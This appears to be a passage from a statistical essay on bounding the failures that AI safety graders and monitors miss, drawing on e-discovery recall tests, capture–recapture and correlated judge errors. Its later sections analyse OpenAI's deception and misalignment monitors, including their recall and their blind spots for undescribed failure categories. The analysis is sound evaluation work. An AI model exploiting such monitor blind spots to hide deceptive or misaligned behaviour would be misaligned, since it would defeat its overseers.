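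Dimm instead proposes a test in stages. For a recall threshold of 75%, reviewers read random documents until they have 25 relevant ones. The search passes if it had found at least 24 of them and fails if it had found at most 14. Otherwise, reviewers continue to 50 relevant documents and apply narrower limits, and so on up to 400. The limits keep the risk of a wrong decision at or below 2.5% whenever the true recall is below 70% or above 80%. On average, the test needs about 50 relevant documents if the true recall is 90% and about 272 if it is exactly 75%. The test gives only a pass or a fail. Calculating recall from the documents read would give a biased result, because a lucky run makes an early pass more likely.

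The following table converts these costs into the number of outputs that experts would have to read to certify a safety grader.

| Method | Outputs to read | At a failure rate of 2% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 400/p | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Staged test, typical | 100/p to 200/p | 5,000 to 10,000 | 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Staged test, minimum | 25/p | 1,250 | 25,000 |
| Accept if no failures found | 12/p | 600 | 12,000 |

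At a failure rate of 0.1%, a test of 10,000 outputs contains about ten failures, which is too few for the first stage of Dimm's test even if experts read every output.

### Using the grader's scores

Many graders give each output a score, such as a probability of harm, and flag outputs that score above a threshold. Testers can use these scores to divide the unflagged outputs into groups, called strata, and audit a random sample from each. To estimate the total number of missed failures, they multiply the failure rate in each sample by the size of its stratum and add up the results.

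Oard and Webber give the example of a collection of 500,000 documents, of which 5,000 are relevant. A search returns 5,000 documents, half of them relevant. If reviewers label 2,400 documents chosen at random from the whole collection, they will usually estimate that it contains between about 3,200 and 7,200 relevant documents. Using 10% of those labels on the returned documents, which make up 1% of the collection, narrows this range by almost a quarter. About 1,360 labels split this way would be as informative as 2,400 chosen at random.

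The most precise way to divide the labels, known as Neyman allocation, samples each stratum in proportion to its size times √(r(1 − r)), where r is its expected failure rate. Suppose a test of 10,000 unflagged outputs contains 20 failures, and experts can read 300 outputs:

| Grader's score | Outputs | Failures | Read in a random audit | Read under Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 200 | 10 | 6 | 50 |
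| Middle | 1,800 | 9 | 54 | 147 |
| Low | 8,000 | 1 | 240 | 103 |

The random audit has a 46% chance of finding at least one failure, and the Neyman audit has a 97% chance. The standard error of the estimated number of failures is 26 with the random audit and 15 with the Neyman audit. A random audit would need about 890 readings to get the standard error down to 15. But the calculation uses the true failure rates, which testers would have to estimate from a pilot sample or an earlier test.

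Testers can also set each output's chance of being read based on its score. They then weight each failure they find by the inverse of that chance, a method called importance weighting. A failure with a 50% chance of being read counts as 2 failures, and one with a 1% chance counts as 100. Every output must have some chance of being read, because the estimate leaves out failures in outputs that had no chance.

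### What low scores still require

Neyman allocation makes the audit better at finding failures, but it gives a weaker bound if the audit finds none. In that case, the number of remaining failures could be as high as about 3 divided by the lowest chance any output had of being read. A random audit of 300 outputs gives each one a 3% chance, so up to 100 failures may remain. The Neyman audit reads only 1.3% of the low-scoring outputs, so up to about 230 failures may remain among them.

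Testers could report a lower figure only by assuming that low-scoring outputs rarely fail, which is another form of the assumption that the grader's sensitivity transfers. This assumption is least reliable for the failures that matter most here, because a grader that does not recognise a type of failure will probably give it a low score. If all 20 failures in the example had low scores, the Neyman audit would miss them all 77% of the time, compared with 54% for the random audit. Oard and Webber point out that a sparse sample of the lowest-ranked documents can also produce false certainty, because if it contains no relevant documents, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero for that part of the collection.

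To show that fewer than one in 1,000 low-scoring outputs are failures, experts have to read about 3,000 of them, the same number as without scores. A reasonable compromise is to read 60 of the 200 outputs just below the threshold and 240 of the rest, spread evenly. In the example, this has a 98% chance of finding a failure, and if it finds none, up to about 120 failures may remain. The standard error is 21, so the estimate is less precise than under Neyman allocation, but the upper bound of 120 depends much less on the scores.

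### When auditors miss failures

These calculations assume that the experts recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only some, the upper bound must be divided by their sensitivity, as for an imperfect grader. Grossman and Cormack report that when two competent teams review the same documents, one team marks as relevant at most about 70% of the documents that the other does. They attribute this more to differing views of relevance than to carelessness. If the experts recognised 70% of failures, the bound for the audit of 300 would rise from 1% to 1.4%, or about 140 failures in 10,000 outputs.

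Auditing only unflagged outputs may make this worse. Dimm notes that reviewers may tend to mark relevant documents as irrelevant when almost everything they read is irrelevant. These errors always make the search look better, because the sample contains none of the documents the search found. Grossman and Cormack therefore have an expert label a shuffled mixture without knowing each document's source. The mixture includes 400 documents that the review identified as relevant, 400 that human reviewers rejected, and 1,600 that the software excluded.

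Such a mixture also covers relevant documents that the software found but reviewers rejected. ACEDS describes a June 2026 study by Redgrave LLP in which a sample of the software's discards contained no relevant documents, so the software reported a recall of 100%. An expert who labelled a random sample of the whole collection without seeing the earlier decisions found a recall of 64%. Some of the difference came from relevant documents that reviewers had rejected. The equivalent in a safety test is a flagged failure that a reviewer dismisses as a false flag. An audit of only the unflagged outputs would miss it.

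If a test produces no flags, testers can mix planted failures into the audit sample instead of flagged outputs. These also measure the auditors' sensitivity. If the auditors recognise 27 of 30 planted failures, the lower limit for their sensitivity is 0.735. If they then find no failures in 300 audited outputs, the split-error method gives an upper bound of 1.7% on the failure rate. As before, the planted failures have to resemble real ones, but here they are used to estimate the auditors' sensitivity instead of the grader's.

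Auditors' false alarms have a large effect because each failure in the sample represents many outputs. In an audit of 300, a single harmless output labelled as a failure adds 33 to the estimated total number of failures and raises the upper bound from 1.0% to 1.6%. A second expert should therefore check every failure the auditors report.

Testers who draw a new sample after an audit finds a failure should pool all their samples, including the first, when they calculate the bound. Reporting only a clean sample makes the bound more likely to be too low. At a true failure rate of 1%, a single audit of 300 outputs finds no failures about 5% of the time, but at least one of three such audits finds none 14% of the time.

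## Estimating what several reviewers all missed

A random audit finds few missed failures because most of the outputs it covers are harmless. Testers can instead have two reviewers search the same outputs separately and compare what they found. The less their lists overlap, the more failures both may have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

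### From animals to failures

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, explain the method before applying it to software. Researchers catch a animals, mark them and release them. On a later day they catch b animals, and c of those carry a mark. If the marked animals have mixed with the rest, the share of marked animals in the second catch should match their share in the whole population, N:

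c/b = a/N, which gives N = a·b/c.

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. In a safety test, reviewer A's flags are the marks and reviewer B's flags are the second catch. Suppose A finds 24 failures, B finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. The estimated total is 24 × 20/16 = 30. Together the reviewers found 24 + 20 − 16 = 28 different failures, so by this estimate they both missed about 2.

The overlap also gives each reviewer's sensitivity. A found 16 of B's 20 failures, or 80%, and B found 16 of A's 24, or 67%. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss 20% × 33% of the 30 failures, which is again 2. The testers don't need a calibration set for this, and the estimate comes from the tested model's own failures.

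The formula is unreliable for small counts, and with no overlap it gives an infinite total. Chapman's correction adds one to each count:

N = (a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1.

Here it gives 29.9. Its standard error is the square root of (a + 1)(b + 1)(a − c)(b − c)/((c + 1)²(c + 2)), or 1.8, so the number missed by both is between 0 and about 5.

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies Chapman's formula to two automatic classifiers that searched 2,000 prediction markets for references to African or Latin American countries. A keyword program found 49, a language-based classifier found 56, and 30 were on both lists. The estimated total is 91. Together the classifiers found 75, so both missed an estimated 16.

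### What the estimate assumes

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is right, apart from chance, if four conditions hold:

- The reviewers work independently, so that whether A finds a failure does not affect B's chance of finding it.
- All failures are equally easy to find.
- The testers correctly match the failures on the two lists.
- Neither reviewer flags harmless outputs.

Biologists must also assume that no animals enter or leave between the two catches. Briand and colleagues note that this assumption holds for inspections, where everyone reads the same document. It also holds for a fixed batch of outputs.

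Matching is easy when reviewers judge whole outputs, because each output has its own number. It is harder when they list separate failures within a long transcript and describe them in their own words. If the testers matched only 12 of their 16 shared failures, they would estimate a total of 40 failures instead of 30.

False flags inflate the estimate in a similar way, because two reviewers rarely make the same mistake. If A and B each also flagged five harmless outputs, with none in common, the estimate would rise from 30 to 45. In the prediction-market study, 24 of the 26 markets that only the language-based classifier found concerned sports or were out of scope. If none of the 24 belonged in the count and nothing else changed, the estimated total would fall from 91 to 52. Testers can prevent this error by having an expert re-read everything that either reviewer flagged.

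Independence and equal difficulty are much harder to guarantee, and re-reading the flagged outputs does not help with either.

### Easy and hard failures

Take 100 failures, of which 50 are easy and 50 are hard. Each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and the reviewers never communicate. The average results are:

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 50 | 100 |
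| Caught by A | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Caught by B | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Caught by both | 40.5 | 0.5 | 41 |
| Missed by both | 0.5 | 40.5 | 41 |

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of total failures is 50 × 50/41 ≈ 61. The reviewers found 59 different failures, so the testers would conclude that about 2 were missed by both, when the true number is 41. They would also estimate each reviewer's sensitivity at 41/50, or 82%, when it is 50%.

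The counts don't show the error, because two reviewers who each caught 82% of 61 equally easy failures would also find 50 each, with 41 in common. Two lists supply only three numbers (failures found by A only, by B only and by both), and the formula uses all three to estimate the total and each reviewer's sensitivity, leaving none to check the assumptions.

Unequal difficulty biases the estimate only if the same failures are hard for both reviewers. Suppose we replace reviewer B with an expert who recognises every failure and reads a random half of the outputs. On average, the expert finds 25 easy and 25 hard failures, and 25 of these 50 are also on A's list (22.5 easy and 2.5 hard). The estimate is then 50 × 50/25 = 100, which is correct, even though A still finds hard failures nine times less often than easy ones. A random audit of the whole batch is therefore a form of capture–recapture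 in which the second sample is random.

### The difficulty function

Software engineers met the same problem when they tried to make systems more reliable by building them twice. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes safety systems with two separately designed channels, either of which can shut down a reactor. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some demands are harder to handle than others, so if one channel has failed, the demand was probably a hard one and the other channel is more likely to fail as well. Even if each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, we therefore can't assume that both fail together on only one in a million.

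For reviewers, let θ(x) be the probability that a reviewer misses failure x. This is the difficulty function. If the reviewers are equally able and work separately, the chance that both miss x is θ(x)². Over all failures, the chance that both miss is the average of θ², which equals

(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

A variance cannot be negative, so the chance that both reviewers miss a failure is at least the square of the average miss rate. The two are equal only if every failure is equally hard. In the example, θ is 0.1 for the easy failures and 0.9 for the hard ones. The average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, so the chance that both miss is 0.5² + 0.16 = 0.41. Hard failures make up 90% of those A misses, so B also misses 82% of the failures A misses.

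If the reviewers find different things hard, the covariance of their two difficulty functions replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Suppose B catches 10% of the failures that are easy for A and 90% of those that are hard for A. Together they miss only 9 of the 100 failures, and both catch 9. The overlap formula then estimates 278 failures instead of 100. B is the best kind of second reviewer for catching failures, even though the formula gives a worse estimate.

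Knight and Leveson tested whether separate work leads to independent errors by having 27 versions of a program written and running them on a million inputs, as Butler and Finelli report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs. Different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

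Butler and Finelli add that testing can disprove independence but can hardly ever establish it when failures are rare. In one example, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together about once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably record no joint failures, even though they are a thousand times more common than independence predicts.

A small calibration set may not reveal that two graders tend to miss the same failures. Two graders that each miss 10% of failures would both miss 1% if their misses were independent. If they actually miss the same 5%, a set of 30 known failures has a 21% chance of containing none that both missed.

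### Panels that flag when any member flags

Shared misses matter even to testers who never estimate the total number of failures. Many testers use several graders and flag an output if any grader does. If two graders each catch half of the failures and their misses are independent, together they should catch 75%. In the example of easy and hard failures, they catch 59%.

The last column of this table gives the upper bound on the failure rate after 10,000 unflagged outputs, using the panel's actual coverage:

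| Graders in the panel | Coverage if misses are independent | Coverage in the example | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.060% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% | 0.051% |
| 5 | 97% | 70% | 0.043% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 83% | 0.036% |

If the graders' misses were independent, five graders would bring the bound down to 0.031%, almost as low as for a perfect grader. In the example, graders after the second help only by catching more of the hard failures, and each has only a 10% chance of catching any given one. If the tested model's failures were all hard, ten graders would catch 65% of them, so the share a panel catches depends on the mix of failures, just as it does for a single grader.

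A majority vote does worse. With five graders, the majority catches 99% of the easy failures and 1% of the hard ones, which is still 50% overall. Adding graders makes the verdicts more consistent but doesn't help the panel catch a larger share of failures.

Testers who know each grader's sensitivity but not how the misses overlap can safely use the best grader's sensitivity, because an any-flag panel catches at least as many failures as its best member. If two graders have sensitivities of 0.8 and 0.5, the bound is at most 0.037%. Assuming independence would lower it only to 0.033%. Running the whole panel on known failures and treating it as a single grader is better, because the result includes whatever overlap there is.

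### How often language-model judges make the same mistakes

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures shared errors among judges that choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right in 91% to 93% of 400 comparisons from RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 comparisons from a safety data set, PKU-SafeRLHF, their accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

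Choosing judges from different companies did not reduce the correlation between them. Frontier judges from different companies had a mean correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. A frontier judge and a small open-weight judge had a correlation of only 0.07. However, the small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they add many errors along with independence.

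Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Nine judges from seven model families had an average error correlation of 0.39. This made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, by the standard formula k/(1 + (k − 1)·ρ) for k judges with correlation ρ. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence.

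Neither study measured misses among harmful outputs. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the reference labels, because when a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is counted as wrong on that item. This matters most for accurate judges, which have few errors of their own. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change in the correlation, but they report this for their ten weaker judges. Kohli's labels are the majority vote of 100 people, so individual mistakes matter less, though some items may have no clear answer.

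If a correlation of 0.56 did apply to misses, the effect would be large. Suppose there are 1,000 failures and two graders that each catch 80%. If their misses were independent, both graders would miss 40 of the same failures. With that correlation, they would both miss about 130 and both catch about 730. Together they would have found 870 failures, and the overlap formula would estimate a total of 877, so the testers would believe that only 7 had been missed.

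An average correlation can hide a weakness that several judges share. Hossain and colleagues describe cases in which a group of judges fails together on certain items. In such cases, the correlation measured across the whole panel can drop even while the panel's majority decisions become less reliable.

### Two decades of software inspection

Software inspectors read a design or requirements document and list its defects. Project managers then want to know how many defects remain so they can decide whether to inspect it again. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* credits Eick and colleagues with bringing capture-recapture from biology to this problem, and *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates its introduction to 1992. Inspection resembles safety review in that people search text for problems of varying subtlety. Researchers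 can check the estimates by using documents whose defects they already know.

Briand and colleagues made this check on four models, using data from real inspections of requirements documents. One model assumes that all inspectors and all defects are alike, one lets inspectors differ in skill, one lets defects differ in difficulty, and one allows both. The models generally underestimated the number of defects. With fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough, and the underestimates could be substantial. They recommend the model in which defects differ in difficulty, with the jackknife estimator, which extrapolates mainly from the number of defects that only one inspector found.

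They also tried to correct the estimates using the errors made on earlier inspections, but this approach had theoretical limits, which their data confirmed. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the broken assumptions lead to underestimates. They proposed an adjustment based on past experience and concluded that it improved the results. A safety tester making such an adjustment would have to assume that reviewers miss the new model's failures as often as they missed the old one's.

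Opinions of the method's practical value were often low. Padberg (2002), in *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections*, called the existing estimates "far too unreliable", citing Briand and colleagues among others. A study that Briand and colleagues cite found that inspectors' own guesses about how much they had caught had a median error of zero, but individual guesses could still have been far too high or too low. Briand and colleagues wanted an objective method as well.

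Most of these tests used documents with a known number of defects. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, argued that the models also need testing on defects that arise in ordinary work.

### Nine screenings of the same records

Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) ran a more recent test with both people and language models, reported in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*. For a review of research on how people interpret one another's gaze, they compared nine screenings of the titles and abstracts of 1,131 records. The lead reviewer did one, a team of four students divided the records among themselves for another, and the other seven were complete runs with ChatGPT or Gemini models. Each screening was meant to keep every record that might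 be eligible. The lead reviewer later confirmed 316 eligible records from the full texts, and none of the nine screenings had kept them all.

Overlooking an eligible record corresponds to missing a failure, and the published counts can be used to test the overlap formula. The estimates in the following table come from applying Lincoln–Petersen to pairs of screenings. The last column gives the number of confirmed records that both screenings missed.

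| Pair of screenings | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated missed by both | Known missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer and student team | 262 and 260 | 212 | 11 | 6 |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 262 and 261 | 216 | 10 | 9 |
| Student team and GPT-5.4 | 260 and 261 | 225 | 6 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 | 244 and 261 | 210 | 8 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 and a repeat of the same run | 261 and 262 | 247 | 1 | 40 |

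The last row shows the effect of shared difficulty. Both runs used the same model and instructions. Although they disagreed about 29 eligible records, the formula estimates one missed record when there were at least 40. A safety tester who ran the same judge twice and took nearly matching flags as evidence that few failures were missed would make the same mistake.

The pairs that included the lead reviewer gave reasonable estimates. The lead reviewer knew the subject far better than the students and also made the final eligibility decisions, which may have favoured that reviewer's own choices. The student team and GPT-5.4 were also a human and machine pair, but their estimate was less than a third of the known misses, so pairing a human with an automated reviewer does not guarantee independence.

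Verification bias also makes the list of known misses incomplete. The researchers read full texts only for records that at least one of four screenings had kept: the lead reviewer's, the students', and one run each of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. So none of the 316 confirmed records could have been missed by all nine screenings. Figalová and colleagues say that the overlap cannot show how many eligible records all four had missed. All four had rejected 209 records. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of these, and when the researchers re-read the titles and abstracts, they could not confidently exclude two.

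### Estimators for unequal difficulty

With more than two reviewers, testers can use how often each failure was found. If many failures appear on only one list, there are probably others that appear on none. Chao's estimator turns this into a lower bound. Let f₁ be the number of failures that exactly one reviewer found and f₂ the number that exactly two found. Then, on average, the number that nobody found is at least about

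f₁²/(2·f₂).

To see why, suppose that many reviewers search and that a given failure is found λ times on average. It is missed by all with probability e^(−λ), found once with probability λe^(−λ), and found twice with probability λ²e^(−λ)/2. The value of λ varies between failures, so we average over them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the average of λe^(−λ) is at most the average of e^(−λ) times the average of λ²e^(−λ). In terms of expected counts, this means that the number of failures missed by everyone is at least f₁²/(2f₂), for any mix of easy and hard failures. For a small number of reviewers, t, the estimate is multiplied by (t − 1)/t.

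For the 50 easy and 50 hard failures, the average results are:

| Reviewers | Failures found | Chao's estimate of the rest | Actually missed by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.0 | 2.0 | 41.0 |
| 3 | 63.5 | 4.5 | 36.5 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 16.8 | 32.8 |
| 5 | 70.5 | 26.6 | 29.5 |

With two or three reviewers, the estimate gives almost no warning of missed failures, while with five it comes close to the true number. This agrees with Briand and colleagues' finding that fewer than four inspectors are too few. But if each reviewer caught only 1% of the hard failures, Chao's estimate with five reviewers would be 5 when 48 had been missed. That would still be correct as a lower bound, but of little use to someone who needs an upper limit.

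Log-linear models are another option when there are at least three reviewers. Fewster (2015), in *Capture Recapture*, describes each animal's record as a "capture history", a row of ones and zeros showing when it was caught. Three reviewers can produce eight such histories. Seven are visible, and the eighth, 000, belongs to failures that nobody found and that therefore never appear in the data. A log-linear model writes the logarithm of the expected count for each history as a sum of terms, one for each reviewer and one for each pair of reviewers who tend to find the same failures. With all the pair terms included, the estimate for the unseen cell is

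n₀₀₀ = n₁₁₁·n₁₀₀·n₀₁₀·n₀₀₁/(n₁₁₀·n₁₀₁·n₀₁₁).

In the example, all three reviewers find 36.5 of the failures, and each of the other visible histories has 4.5. The formula gives 36.5 unseen failures, which is exactly right because the example's catch rates, 90% and 10%, are symmetric. If the reviewers catch 1% of the hard failures instead of 10%, the formula gives 0.5 unseen failures when the true number is about 49.

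This model has seven parameters for seven visible counts, so it fits any data perfectly. Its accuracy depends on the three reviewers agreeing no more or less than their pairwise agreement implies, which can't be tested without knowing the unseen count.

### Equal fit, different totals

Simpler models leave some of the data free for checking their fit. With three reviewers, the data in the example would usually show that some failures are harder to find than others, but not how hard the hardest ones are. Each row of the following table describes a different mix of failures, but all of them give the same average results: 36.5 failures found by all three reviewers, 13.5 by exactly two and 13.5 by exactly one.

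| Chance of catching a hard failure | Easy failures (chance of catching each) | Hard failures | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48 (91%) | 33 | 17 |
| 10% | 50 (90%) | 50 | 36.5 |
| 5% | 51 (89%) | 89 | 76 |
| 2% | 51 (89%) | 206 | 194 |

No amount of data from these three reviewers would favour one row over another, so a tester choosing the best-fitting model could not decide between estimates of 17 and 194 missed failures. Adding reviewers would narrow the range, because they would find some of the hard failures. They would still miss any failures that no reviewer can recognise, and adding 500 of those to any row would leave every observed count unchanged.

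Knowing how much the failures vary in difficulty does not fully solve the problem either. In *Evaluating Estimators of the Numbers of Females With Cubs-Of-The-Year*, Cherry, White and colleagues simulated nine estimators for counting female grizzly bears with cubs around Yellowstone National Park. They found that the coefficient of variation of the bears' chances of being sighted, a common measure of spread, did not by itself adequately describe how differences in those chances affected the estimates.

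Low overlap between careful reviewers' lists is good evidence that many failures remain undetected, provided that the testers have removed false flags and matched the lists correctly. High overlap is much weaker evidence that few remain, because reviewers with the same blind spots also tend to find the same failures.

### When neither reviewer finds anything

In the running example, neither reviewer flags any of the 10,000 outputs, so a, b and c are all zero. The Lincoln–Petersen formula then gives 0 × 0/0, which is undefined, and Chao's estimator also divides zero by zero. Chapman's correction gives 1 × 1/1 − 1 = 0, but only because it adds one to each count. The estimate would be the same whether the reviewers were perfect or never read the outputs.

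The overlap method uses the failures that reviewers find to estimate how well they detect failures, so it needs some findings. If only one reviewer finds anything, the overlap is zero. For example, if A finds 3 failures and B finds none, Chapman's formula estimates a total of 3, as if A had caught every failure, although B's empty list provides no check on A.

If two reviewers find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is still lower than if one reviewer finds none, provided that the second catches failures the first misses. How much lower depends on their combined sensitivity, which the testers have to measure on known failures. Suppose they plant 30 failures in the batch, and at least one reviewer catches 27 of them. The split-error method then gives an upper bound of 0.050%, the same as for a single grader who caught 27 of 30, provided that the planted failures are as hard to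 recognise as the model's own.

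## What developers disclose about their graders

People outside a company cannot plant failures in its tests or re-read its unflagged outputs, so they can correct a published failure rate for misses only if the developer discloses the grader's sensitivity and the number of known failures used to measure it. OpenAI publishes sensitivity figures for its monitors for deception and misbehaviour in its models, but gives none alongside its harmful-content scores.

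### Harmful-content scores

The main score in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is "not_unsafe", the share of answers that a language-model grader did not classify as violating OpenAI's policy. On four sets of jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's refusals, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.995, 0.999, 0.999 and 0.995. The card does not report how many prompts each score is based on. A score of 0.999 could mean 1 flag in 1,000 answers, which gives a 95% interval for the flag rate of 0.003% to 0.56%, or 10 in 10,000, which gives 0.05% to 0.18%. Neither interval accounts for violations that the grader missed.

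By August 2025, OpenAI's models had nearly perfect scores on its standard test, so the company added a harder set of conversations called Production Benchmarks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. Harder cases make failures more common and easier to count. But a case could enter the benchmark only if someone noticed that an answer was bad, so kinds of failure that graders and reviewers overlook may be missing. Three earlier models still scored a perfect 1.000 on extremism, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.925.

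OpenAI's staff re-read some of the answers behind poor scores. GPT-5.5's score on hate fell to 0.868, from 0.943 for the previous model, and OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. According to the GPT-5 card, reviewers found that the answers behind a worse score on sexual exploitation did violate policy but were of low severity. Re-reading answers already marked as failures can't find the failures a grader missed, and OpenAI describes no similar re-reading for the scores of 1.000.

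People checked one grader, which looks for factual errors in GPT-5's answers. They judged claims that the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI's researchers inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. This supports the grader's verdicts on the claims it extracted, but the check did not cover statements that it never extracted.

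The lowest failure rates come from simulated use, in which OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, has the new model write a new final answer, and labels the result automatically. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would not violate its harassment policy, so 0.0466% would. If the grader caught 80% of violations and raised no false flags, the true rate would be 0.058%. If it wrongly flagged one in 2,000 compliant outputs, there might be no violations at all. Because the grader's error rates are unpublished, the estimate is far less precise than its four decimal places suggest.

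In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI words its estimate more carefully, saying that about 0.056% of conversation turns "would be marked as potentially violating" the same policy. The figure estimates how many turns would be flagged, not how many are failures. OpenAI also calls the method experimental and says that its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

### Recomputing the GPT-5 deception rate

The GPT-5 card gives enough information to correct one rate for grader error, the rate of deceptive answers. OpenAI calls an answer deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. A monitor checked the models' chains of thought (their written reasoning) in a large set of conversations representative of real use, and it flagged about 2.1% of responses from gpt-5-thinking and 4.8% from the earlier model o3. On an internal data set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, OpenAI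 estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall (sensitivity) at 84%.

Multiplying the flag rate by the precision removes the false flags, and dividing by the recall adds back the misses:

2.1% × 0.81/0.84 = 2.0%.

In 10,000 responses, the monitor would raise 210 flags, 170 correct and 40 false, and would miss about 32 deceptive responses. The false flags and misses nearly cancel, so correcting for them hardly changes the published rate.

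This calculation assumes that the precision was also 81% in real use. Precision depends on how common deception is, and OpenAI doesn't state what share of its data set was deceptive. If it was half, the two figures imply that the monitor flagged about 20% of honest conversations. In real use it flagged only 2.1% of all responses, so the precision could not have carried over. If the share was 5%, the implied false-flag rate is 1.0%, and the correction for a known false-flag rate gives quite different results:

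| | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published flag rate | 2.1% | 4.8% | 0.44 |
| Corrected, precision of 81% in real use | 2.0% | 4.6% | 0.44 |
| Corrected, false-flag rate of 1.0% in real use | 1.3% | 4.5% | 0.28 |

In the last row, the improvement over o3 is larger than OpenAI claimed. A reader cannot tell from the card alone which of the last two rows is correct.

The size of the data set is also missing. If it contained 50 deceptive conversations and the monitor caught 42, the 95% interval for the recall would run from 71% to 93%, and the corrected rate in the middle row could be from 1.8% to 2.4%. OpenAI says the figures combine minor and more concerning types of deception. If four-fifths of the cases were minor, a monitor that caught 95% of the minor cases and 40% of the serious ones would have an overall recall of 84%.

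### Recall by difficulty in the GPT-5.5 card

Eight months later, OpenAI published a much more useful breakdown. OpenAI replayed internal coding sessions up to a fixed point and let GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4 Thinking continue. A monitor then rated the final turn from 0 to 4 for the severity of any misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what the user or the company wants. For both models, it rated 0.01% of cases at severity 3 and none at severity 4.

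OpenAI reports these results for the monitor on known cases:

| Known cases | Rated severity 3 or higher |
|---|---|
| 21 real transcripts that people had labelled severity 3 | 97.6% |
| 63 real transcripts that people had labelled borderline severity 3 | 69% |
| Severity-3 cases, after removing their category from the monitor's instructions | less than half |

The monitor rated each transcript ten times, so 97.6% is about 205 of 210 ratings, but those ratings cover only 21 failures. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 every time, the lower confidence limit on its sensitivity would be 84%. Pooling the clear and borderline transcripts gives a sensitivity of 76%.

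The last row measures how the monitor might perform on a kind of failure that nobody has described to it, which an ordinary calibration set cannot show. OpenAI labelled each example with its category, deleted that category (or nearly all the detail about it) from the instructions, and ran the monitor again. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at severity 2 or higher. But people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, so more than half of these severity-3 cases would have gone unread. OpenAI says it is developing further stages to pick out unusual cases rated 1 or 2. The result may be optimistic, because people had already recognised every category that OpenAI removed, and an unforeseen one could be harder to spot.

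None of these recall figures covers severity 4, where the count was zero. The text does not give the number of replayed cases, but the nonzero severity 3 rate, which rounds to 0.01%, requires at least about 6,700 if it is a plain proportion. If the monitor were perfect and the cases independent, the upper bound on the severity 4 rate would be at most 0.045%. If the monitor caught only half of severity 4 cases, the bound would be at most 0.09%, nine times the published severity 3 rate. OpenAI calls the results additional evidence of a low propensity for severe misalignment in internal use, which is a fairly modest conclusion.

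### Rare and sensitive conversations

A detector of users in distress has to find something even rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post from October of that year, estimates how often conversations show certain signs:

| Signs | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
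| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

A positive here is a conversation with signs of distress, whether or not the model answered well. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. OpenAI gives no figure for recall or precision and does not say whether it corrected the estimates for either.

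The omission matters a lot at rates this low. If the detector flagged 0.01% of messages, the true share could be 0.005%, with perfect recall and about one false flag in every 20,000 harmless messages, or 0.02%, with 50% recall and no false flags. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods develop.

The post also claims that a model update reduced poor responses in real mental-health conversations by 65%. A relative figure like this is less sensitive to recall, since a constant recall cancels out when the later rate is divided by the earlier one. But the figure covers only conversations that the detector finds. Suppose the update cut poor responses from 100 to 35 in detected conversations and from 100 to 90 in undetected ones. The reduction would be 65% among detected conversations but only 38% overall. This pattern is plausible if indirect signs of distress are hard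 for both the detector and the model to recognise.

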